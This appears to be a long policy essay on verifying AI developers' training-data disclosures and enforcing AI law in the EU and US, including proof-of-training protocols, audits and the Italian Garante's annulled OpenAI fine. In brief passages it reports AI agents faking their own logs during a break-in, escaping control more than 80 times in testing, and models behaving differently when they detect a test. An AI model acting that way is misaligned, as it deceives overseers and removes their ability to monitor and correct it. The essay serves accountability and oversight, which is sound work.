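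When the training data is open, a checker can search it for text the model produces. Shi and colleagues used infini-gram, an index that can search an entire training set for word sequences of any length. With such an index, a researcher can find every training document that shares phrases with a suspicious paragraph from OLMo. A match shows that the words were in the data, but not which of several copies influenced the answer. Other methods estimate how much each training document affected an output, but they too are limited to the documents the developer provides.

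### Proof of training data

A more promising approach is to have the developer create evidence during training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this a "Proof-of-Training-Data". The proposals differ in detail, but a typical protocol would work like this:

1. Before training, Northgate computes a fingerprint of each document, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results, until one remains. It files that final fingerprint with the regulator, which learns nothing about the documents from it.
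2. Northgate also commits to the model's random starting weights and to the random numbers that will determine the order of the data.
3. During training, it logs which documents it used at each step and regularly saves a snapshot of the weights.
4. Afterwards, an inspector picks some of the stretches between snapshots, repeats the training with the logged documents, and checks that the result matches the next snapshot.

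The final fingerprint, called a Merkle root, makes it easy to check whether a particular document was in the set. Even with a billion documents, Northgate could prove that one was included by supplying about 30 other fingerprints.

Unlike the tests on finished models, this protocol can show that nothing is missing from the disclosure. If the logged documents account for every change from the random starting weights to the finished model, the developer did not use a hidden dataset. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) stresses that the starting weights must be checked too, because a developer could train on secret data first and present the result as an untrained model.

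The computing power needed for the check depends on how much training the inspector repeats. Suppose Northgate saved 1,001 snapshots, which makes 1,000 stretches, and trained on the hidden novels in ten of them. An inspector who repeated 50 stretches chosen at random would use about 5% of the original computing power and have a 40% chance of repeating at least one of the ten. For a 90% chance, the inspector would have to repeat about 206 stretches. Spreading the novels evenly through training wouldn't help Northgate hide them, because then every stretch would contain some.

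A training log proves less on its own. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident training record but acknowledges that the record doesn't verify that the training was carried out as recorded. The record's fingerprint is built from document ID numbers, so a law should require fingerprints of the text itself. Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, so inspectors must accept small differences. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a forger can use that tolerance to substitute other data in the log. Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught all the attacks known in 2023, but better attacks may have been developed since.

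Inspectors may not need to see the data. Under the scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), they would receive only fingerprints, and the checks would run on the developer's own computers. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting a developer prove mathematically that it followed the rules without revealing anything else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a protocol, but only for adjusting a small part of an existing model. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to define and build such proofs for training as a whole.

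No protocol can show that a document is labeled correctly. Northgate could fingerprint a pirated novel and record it as licensed. It could also have another model rewrite the novel and list the result as synthetic text, and the fingerprint would not match the original novel's. Only contracts and records of where each file came from can expose these false labels.

### Courts and auditors

So far, documents have been more useful in court than tests of models. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of its model.

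Courts can also order a developer to open its training data to the other side, as happened in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. Shen and colleagues warn that a non-specialist would probably search only for exact phrases. A looser search needs a threshold, because different books share phrases. To build their set of texts not used in training, Shi and colleagues split each text into overlapping 13-word sequences and rejected the text if 20% or more of its sequences appeared in the training data. The texts that passed still had an average overlap of 5.31%. A court order should therefore name the search method and the threshold, and let the claimant bring a technical expert.

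The order should also cover the files as the developer first obtained them. If Northgate reworded the novels before training, only the earlier files would contain the novelist's sentences. Inspectors see only what the developer loads onto the computer, so they need a way to confirm that the developer trained on those files, such as a fingerprint filed before training.

An independent auditor can examine the whole list, not just the works of claimants in a lawsuit. The auditor would start by checking that the list and the training log show the same total number of tokens. Suppose Heron's log shows a million training steps of 12 million tokens each, or 12 trillion tokens. If Northgate's list left out the 13-billion-token collection of novels, it would not account for about 1,080 steps' worth of text. An estimate based on electricity use would miss this gap, since an error of just 1% would be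 120 billion tokens. Developers repeat some documents during training, so the auditor also needs to know how many times each one was used.

Next, the auditor should choose a random sample of documents and trace each back to a download record, contract or invoice. If Northgate chose the sample, it could leave out documents it wanted to hide. The auditor can use payrolls and interviews to check claims about data workers. An audit can miss data that Northgate kept out of its records, so regulators also need complaints and tips from staff.

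Illinois's yearly audits will cover safety frameworks, but neither the EU's public summary nor California's AB 2013 requires an audit of training data. There may also be too few qualified auditors. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" to verify what developers report.

### Testing claims about how a system works

Outside testing works best against absolute claims. If Northgate says that Heron never gives instructions for making a nerve agent, a single answer containing them disproves the claim. Testers can also submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results, without knowing how the model works internally.

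Tests are much better at showing that a model does something than at proving that it doesn't. If Heron gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. That could still mean nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a day if Heron receives a million similar requests daily. This estimate holds only if the test questions resemble real ones and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. Northgate could also give testers a more cautious version than its customers use. A regulator that can demand access to a model, such as the AI Office, should therefore compare the two versions.

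Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. A tool called a sparse autoencoder separates that activity into thousands of "features", many of which seem to correspond to a recognisable idea. Ertan and colleagues used one to check that their reworded texts kept the original meaning. A researcher might find a feature linked to deception, strengthen or suppress it, and see whether the model's answers change. If they do, that is good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour in the cases tested.

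Interpretability gives only a partial account of why a model acted as it did. Researchers' labels for a model's features are interpretations, and the model may produce the same behavior through a mechanism they haven't found. If a bank says its model ignores applicants' ethnicity, failing to find an "ethnicity" feature doesn't confirm the claim, because the model could rely on postcodes. Comparing decisions across groups would be a better check. Interpretability also can't recover a list of training documents from the weights. For now, regulators can use it to decide what to test or which records to request, but a law shouldn't make a penalty depend on an explanation of a model's inner workings.

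### Records to require from the start

Most of these checks fail if the developer kept poor records, and nobody can recreate the records years later. A law should therefore require developers to create and keep:

- a register of every document, with its fingerprint, source, date of collection and licence
- the link between each reworded, translated or synthetic text and the material it came from
- the filtering code and a record of what it removed
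- the training code, the order of the data, and regular snapshots of the weights
- contracts and invoices for data, and pay records for data workers
- test results, including failures, with the exact prompts and the version of the model tested
- logs of what AI agents did on other people's systems, stored where the agents can't alter them

The last item matters because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs during the Hugging Face break-in.

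The developer should file the combined fingerprint of its data before training begins, and another whenever it adds data. This costs little, reveals no secrets, and prevents the developer from quietly rewriting the register after a complaint.

Storing text is also cheap. At about four bytes a token, Heron's 12 trillion tokens take 48 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Keeping many snapshots takes more space. If Heron has a trillion weights at two bytes each, one snapshot takes 2 terabytes and 1,000 snapshots take 2,000 terabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training. A legislature could reasonably require frequent snapshots only from the largest developers.

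A developer that finds child sexual abuse images in its data must remove them, and a court may order it to destroy pirated books. In both cases, it should keep each file's fingerprint and a record of where it came from. A fingerprint identifies only exact copies, so the developer should also give a sealed set of the pirated books to the independent custodian, to be held until authors can no longer sue. Personal data needs similar protection, with access limited to inspectors and people asking about their own information.

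The register should be kept for at least the ten years that the EU's code of practice sets for old documentation, and longer if the model is still on sale or a case is pending. The law should also penalise missing records in their own right and let a court presume that they would have supported the claimant. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide would benefit from keeping no records.

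## Run an investigation from the first request to the fine

A regulator can check a developer's records only if it can demand them and has staff who understand them. In the EU, the European Commission investigates and fines developers of general-purpose models, and its AI Office carries out most of this work. No American agency has that job, so officials there have relied on consumer protection laws far older than AI models.

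### Who can report a breach

Suppose an engineer at Northgate, the imaginary developer of Heron, discovers that the company took a collection of novels from a pirate site and described it in Heron's public summary as licensed text. The engineer can report this to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes this tool and two other channels. Only people with a professional connection to a developer may use the whistleblower tool, and it is the only one of the three that accepts anonymous reports. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who the engineer is.

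A company that builds its product on Heron has a separate way to complain. It must email a signed complaint, with reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the claim. The company must give its name, and Northgate may later read the complaint using its right to see the case file. Under those conditions, few companies will accuse a supplier they depend on.

The novelist can use neither channel. The third is a web form open to anyone, but only for complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. The form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the duties on training summaries, copyright and documentation. Authors can still write to the AI Office, but they have no formal way to complain that a summary is false, even though the summaries are partly meant to help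 them. A drafter should give authors and their societies the same right to complain as companies that build on a model.

### From informal talks to a formal request

The AI Office usually starts by talking to a developer. It doesn't have to prove anything at this stage, and the developer doesn't have to answer. Until August 2026, the office could do nothing more. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that some smaller developers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory summary. Northgate could prolong this stage for months by attending every meeting and sending papers it had already published.

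A request for information under Article 91 ends that. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It doesn't need evidence of a breach, only a reason to think the information is necessary to assess compliance. Northgate can ask for more time, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, requires it to ask before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the delay would harm the investigation.

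A company can delay more effectively by answering a vague question narrowly. If the AI Office asks whether Heron's summary is accurate, Northgate can say yes and attach the summary. If the office asks for the contract and invoice behind every collection Northgate listed as licensed, Northgate has to produce a contract for the novels, forge one or admit it has none.

The Commission can fine a developer for a false, incomplete or missing answer, but only through the same long procedure as for any other breach. Daily penalties would work faster. PPC Land reports that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act introduced them, at up to 5% of average daily turnover, along with powers to inspect and seal premises. These powers appear to cover the AI systems that the office supervises, but not the underlying models. A legislature should extend them to models, since an inspector would want to see a developer's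 training records.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, said that they were less simple than the title implied and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

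A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described two strands, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked developers how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor a model's use after release, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations. The copyright strand covered compliance with EU copyright law, including the public summary. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the Commission aimed this strand especially at companies that had skipped the voluntary talks and published no summary.

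The Commission has not named the recipients. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. This saves a small staff some work, but it lets a developer avoid a formal request by attending meetings. Article 101 makes it an offence to give a false answer to a formal request, but not to make a false statement in a meeting.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have gone from volunteering documents to receiving formal requests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission would not say whether either company had received a formal request. In October, Euronews reported that both had received one about the summer's hacking incidents, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which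 summarises the Euronews report, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

In November the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies' earlier answers are not public, but the Commission probably didn't get a full account the first time, since it still had to ask how many incidents had occurred.

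Outsiders can't easily judge the Commission's speed either. It confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. A law could require the regulator to publish a log of whom it asked for information, when, and whether they answered on time, without revealing the answers.

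### Testing the model

If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Its decision must state what access it needs and by when. The access can include the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model and anything else the developer's employees can reach. The Commission may also make Northgate switch off its logging so that it can't see which questions the inspectors ask Heron.

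Northgate could try to delay by providing a connection too slow for thousands of tests, but the decision can set a minimum speed. It could also object to the outside experts the Commission appoints. The Commission must consider any contracts those experts had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and that many of them have probably worked for a developer.

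An evaluation would do little to expose the pirated novels. Tests of a finished model are unreliable evidence of what it was trained on, and the procedural regulation's examples of access don't mention training data. Those examples aren't exhaustive, so the Commission could argue that it may inspect the data, but requesting the records under Article 91 would be safer.

Evaluations are more useful for claims about safety, and some developers allow them without a formal decision. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

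### Orders and commitments

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised serious concern. It doesn't need an evaluation to order Northgate to correct a false summary.

The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and drop the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often settle without a finding that they broke the law. The AI Act allows this only for commitments to address systemic risks, so Northgate couldn't use it to settle a case about its summary. A developer accused of weak security could delay the case by making an inadequate offer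 and improving it slightly at each meeting. The AI Act sets no deadline for the dialogue, but a drafter could add one of, say, 60 days.

The procedural regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures in emergencies, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must show urgency, a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a breach that is apparent at first sight. This power is vulnerable in court. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), from a technology industry group, objected in April that the AI Act grants such powers only over AI systems, and that an implementing regulation can't create new ones for models. It also objected that developers would have no right to be heard before measures are imposed. The Commission kept the power in the final text, so the first developer to receive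 such an order will probably raise both points.

### The reply, the fine and the appeal

Before fining Northgate, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The March draft, which PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* examined, set the minimum at 14. Northgate's reply may run to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The page limit is a sensible protection for a small office, provided that the Commission also rejects annexes that contain argument instead of evidence.

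Once Northgate receives the findings, it can also see the evidence against it. It gets every document the findings cite, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted if they promise not to share it with Northgate. This arrangement could work well in American disclosure cases too, because it lets a company defend itself without learning its competitors' secrets.

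Disputes about confidentiality are likely to cause delay. Suppose the file contains Calder Press's contracts with other developers, and Calder claims they are all confidential. The Commission can require Calder to justify each claim, and can treat a contract as non-confidential if Calder doesn't. When the Commission rejects a claim, it must allow a week for objections and, if Calder objects, at least another week before it discloses anything. It can handle many claims at once, so two weeks may be enough unless Calder goes to court.

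Northgate can't easily wait for the case to expire. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, as when a false summary stays online, the five years start only when it ends. If Northgate gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission would have until October 2031. Each new request, demand for access or invitation to a dialogue would restart the five years, up to a limit of October 2036. Time spent in court doesn't count. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed because of false information.

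To impose the fine, the Commission must prove that Northgate broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The engineer's report would help, but Northgate could dismiss an anonymous account as a grudge, so an internal message about the pirate site would be much stronger evidence. Northgate would then have about two months to appeal to the EU courts. The Commission fined X two years after opening its case, and X's appeal is still pending. A developer that releases a new model every few months may have retired the one in dispute long before a court rules.

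### Staff and caseload

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But the office also promotes AI and funds research, and in the July count 34 people worked on regulation and compliance, about one for each company that received a request.

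The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The 2026 amendments have given the office more to supervise, including AI inside the largest online platforms. Member states enforce the rules on notices and labels for most other systems. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority to contact.

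Regulators and developers also recruit from the same small group of experts. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the guide to SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups urge the EU to build its own capacity to check what developers report, such as how much computing power they used. They also call on the Commission, which was still asking questions at the end of November, to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

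### Enforcement in the United States

American cases depend on which older law an official or plaintiff can use. The table compares the main routes with the EU's.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What they must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (EU) | The European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, for a fine | A fine; an order to comply; withdrawal of the model |
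| AB 2013, through California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private plaintiffs who lost money | An unlawful business practice | A court order; the return of money; penalties, but only for public officials |
| SB 53 (California) | The attorney general only | A missing or false document, an unreported incident or a broken safety framework | A civil penalty |
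| FTC Act (federal) | The Federal Trade Commission | An unfair or deceptive practice | An order to stop; usually a penalty only if the company then breaks the order |
| Public nuisance (California) | Mainly public officials | Serious interference with the public's rights | An order to end the nuisance |

AB 2013 doesn't say who enforces it. Public officials can enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets them sue over a business practice that breaks almost any other law, without showing that anyone lost money. A private plaintiff has to show a loss, which the novelist probably can't do. Several officials may sue, but none is required to read the disclosures, so a vague disclosure could stay online for years without anyone in government looking at it.

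Under SB 53, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue. The office that first learns of a problem therefore has to persuade the attorney general, whose lawyers have to weigh an AI case against their work on fraud, pollution and health care.

**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** protects American consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that the FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. *The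 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. If a company refuses to hand over documents, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

The FTC requests marketing materials so it can compare what a company told customers with what it did, because a deception case usually needs a misleading claim. A developer that promises nothing about its training data or testing is much harder to accuse, so deception law gives developers a reason to publish less unless they have a separate duty to disclose.

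**California v. OpenAI** began on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but removed safeguards during experiments and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The statutes listed on its first page don't include SB 53. It would have been difficult to claim that OpenAI violated that law by failing to report the break-in, since the Office of Emergency Services had said that no report was due.

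Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But according to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions.

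Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. The case is at an early stage. If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, the case illustrates an advantage of the EU's procedure, under which an incomplete answer is itself an offence and the regulator doesn't first have to prove that the underlying conduct was unlawful.

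### What to settle in the statute

A disclosure law should name one agency to receive the disclosures, demand the records behind them and bring cases. One model is the bill by Senators Schatz and Warner, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the US Department of Commerce, according to Mills. A single agency can build expertise, but it also gives a government one place to apply pressure. The FTC's chair, for instance, also co-chairs President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", and Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate scrutiny from the government. Favouritism would be easier to spot if the agency published its criteria for opening cases and its reasons for closing them.

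The agency also needs a budget that doesn't depend on yearly political bargaining. The EU already charges very large online platforms a fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, and a disclosure law could charge AI developers in the same way. If the agency had 160 staff who each cost €150,000 a year, it would need €24 million a year, or an average of €800,000 from each of 30 developers. A company of Northgate's size could easily afford that, though small developers should pay much less.

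Private suits are a useful backup when an agency is too busy or too timid to act. They work for visible breaches, such as a missing summary or a blank field, because the plaintiff doesn't need access to the developer's files. If the agency hasn't acted within 60 days of a complaint, the law could let companies that build on the model and authors' societies sue for an order to publish the missing information. They could recover their legal costs but no damages, so lawyers would have little reason to file hundreds of suits over trivial errors. Claims that a disclosure is false should stay with the agency, which can demand the records.

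The EU's year-long grace period was too lenient in one respect, because the AI Office could not compel an answer. Companies need time to learn new duties, so a legislature could reasonably delay fines for an inadequate summary by six months. But the power to demand records and the penalty for lying in reply should apply from the first day.

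## Settle which government may enforce

A regulator can prove a breach and still lose if a court decides that another authority should have handled the case. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, lost a €15 million fine against OpenAI this way in March 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante's decision was the only final GDPR decision that any European authority had made about the launch of generative AI.

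### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. The Garante opened an inquiry, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users.

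On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it trained on their data, let them object, and add an age check. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media and agree the content with the Garante first. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. For the campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought advertisements in two papers and started work on a video, all without the Garante's agreement.

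The final decision, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), found several breaches, two of which directly concern training data. The first was about the legal basis for training. Before an organisation uses personal data, the GDPR requires it to identify one of six legal grounds and be able to prove it did. OpenAI relied on "legitimate interests", which allows some uses of data without consent. But the first drafts of its assessments dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after it launched ChatGPT. The Garante therefore found OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a ground in time. It left open whether legitimate interests could justify the training, so summaries that say OpenAI had no legal basis go further than the decision.

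The second breach was a lack of transparency. OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. It did not disclose that OpenAI trained on personal data from the web. OpenAI pointed to a line in the policy about improving its services and to research papers it had published since 2019. The Garante replied that ordinary people would not take "improving" a service to mean training a model, and had no reason to look for the papers. Drafters of other disclosure laws could use this reasoning, since a developer can publish information where the people it concerns will never see it.

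Of the €15 million, €9 million was for these two breaches and the missing age checks, €320,000 was for failing to report the data leak to the Garante, and €5.68 million was for disobeying the order about the campaign. The total was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it appealed.

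### How an Irish office decided the matter

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company whose use of data affects people in several EU countries normally deals with one lead authority. This is the authority in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment, meaning an office with real and lasting activity. The lead authority decides cases in cooperation with the other authorities concerned. If a company has no EU establishment, it has no lead authority, and each country's authority can act on its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but it gained one during the Italian case.

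| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's data protection authority recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI |
| 18 March 2026 | The Rome court annuls the decision |

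OpenAI argued that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland in February 2024. The Garante said it had handed over all ongoing matters, such as whether legitimate interests could justify the training, and kept only the breaches that were already complete. It considered OpenAI's failure to report the leak, for example, complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour deadline passed and the Irish subsidiary did not yet exist.

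Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company creates its first EU establishment before the case ends. The opinion also notes that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches. The Garante took this to mean that cases about completed breaches stay with the original authority. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla read "mainly" as describing which cases are most common, and held that any case without a final decision must move.

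She also reasoned that if jurisdiction depended on the type of breach, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew which authority could rule on it, and one case could be split between two countries. Other authorities investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland. The GDPR lets a national authority act alone on urgent or purely local matters, or when the lead authority declines a case, but Colla found that none of these exceptions applied. She annulled the whole decision, including the campaign, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

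### Whether the court was right

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the law professor Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga argue that the court explained how Italy lost its power over the case but not how Ireland gained any. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment, and OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland at the time of these breaches. Ireland may therefore be unable to punish them, which would leave no authority that can.

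One example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. Under the Rome court's reasoning, if DeepSeek opened a genuine office in one EU country a month before the first fine, every authority with a pending case would lose it.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm defends the ruling in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), arguing that the case "merely changes hands" and that Ireland will presumably deal with the alleged breaches. The court's test is easier to apply, because a date is harder to dispute than whether a breach has ended. Christakis and Monga are a little unfair to say the court ignored the difference between completed and continuing breaches, since the court discusses it at length in the judgment. But the court assumes that Ireland can take over, and no court has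 tested that assumption.

The ruling also lets a company already under investigation influence who will judge it. Colla made no finding that OpenAI did this deliberately, and a company with millions of European users has ordinary reasons to open an office there. The privacy group noyb complained that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies (PPC Land, 2026), although many of those fines are under appeal. Ireland has had more success without fines. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. It also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using EU users' posts to train Grok.

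In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, lists no appeal. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice should settle the question.

A legislature can avoid the problem by keeping each case with the authority that had jurisdiction when formal proceedings opened. If it prefers to let cases move to another authority, it should state that the new authority can punish earlier conduct and use the evidence already collected. It should also protect emergency powers. Cross-Border Data Forum points out that the Garante's 2023 order led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks, long before the fine.

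### Central and national enforcement of the AI Act

The AI Act avoids this dispute for general-purpose models, because only the European Commission can enforce the duties on their developers. If Northgate, the imaginary developer of Heron, moved its European office from Paris to Dublin while the Commission was investigating its training summary, the Commission would continue the investigation. The GDPR still governs any personal data in the same training set, so Northgate would also answer to a national authority for privacy.

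A drawback of central enforcement is that no other authority can step in if the Commission is slow. OpenAI had no lead authority at the time of the ChatGPT fault, so the Garante did not have to wait for one and acted ten days later.

The duties to label deepfakes and tell people when AI is being used have the opposite weakness. National authorities enforce most of them, and most member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs. A company that doesn't label its deepfakes faces little risk of a penalty in a country where no authority is responsible for checking. A drafter could let the central regulator enforce these duties in any country that missed the deadline, until that country names an authority.

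### State laws and federal override in the United States

In the United States, the dispute is over whether states should be able to enforce their own AI laws. Under a doctrine called preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language again by November. Congress didn't adopt it, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead.

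The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, to consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override the states' own.

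A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade a court. It could argue that California is regulating businesses in other states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it rejected pork producers' challenge to California's ban on selling meat from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from elsewhere. The compelled speech argument looks more promising, but a company, xAI, brought the leading case that uses it against a training data law. The communications agency would face a different problem because Congress has never clearly given it power over AI models. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in 2026 despite the order.

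Congress could override the states much more securely, and members have drafted at least two proposals this year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the first, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

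In September, Senate negotiators were working on a second draft. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither proposal had displaced California's training data law by 18 November, when the state was still defending it in court. Both proposals, like the TRAIN Act, would have to start again in January.

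The case for one national rule is that developers release the same model in every state. California and New York will soon set different deadlines for reporting that a developer has lost control of a model, and the developer may have to file separate reports about the same event. AB 2013 also affects developers and customers across the country, though only Californians elect the legislators who wrote it.

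The states can reply that no national rule exists yet. Without their laws, American developers would have no general duty to publish a safety framework or describe their training data. The states have also tried different approaches, such as Illinois's yearly audit, and Congress can copy whichever works best. Complying with all three frontier laws is a modest burden because their definitions are nearly identical.

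The argument for a national rule is therefore much stronger if Congress replaces the state duties than if it only suspends them. Audits twice a year would be stricter than anything the states require, but a safety audit wouldn't tell the novelist whether a developer had used her book. If a federal law suspended AB 2013 without requiring developers to disclose their training data, she would lose even the vague disclosures that California requires.

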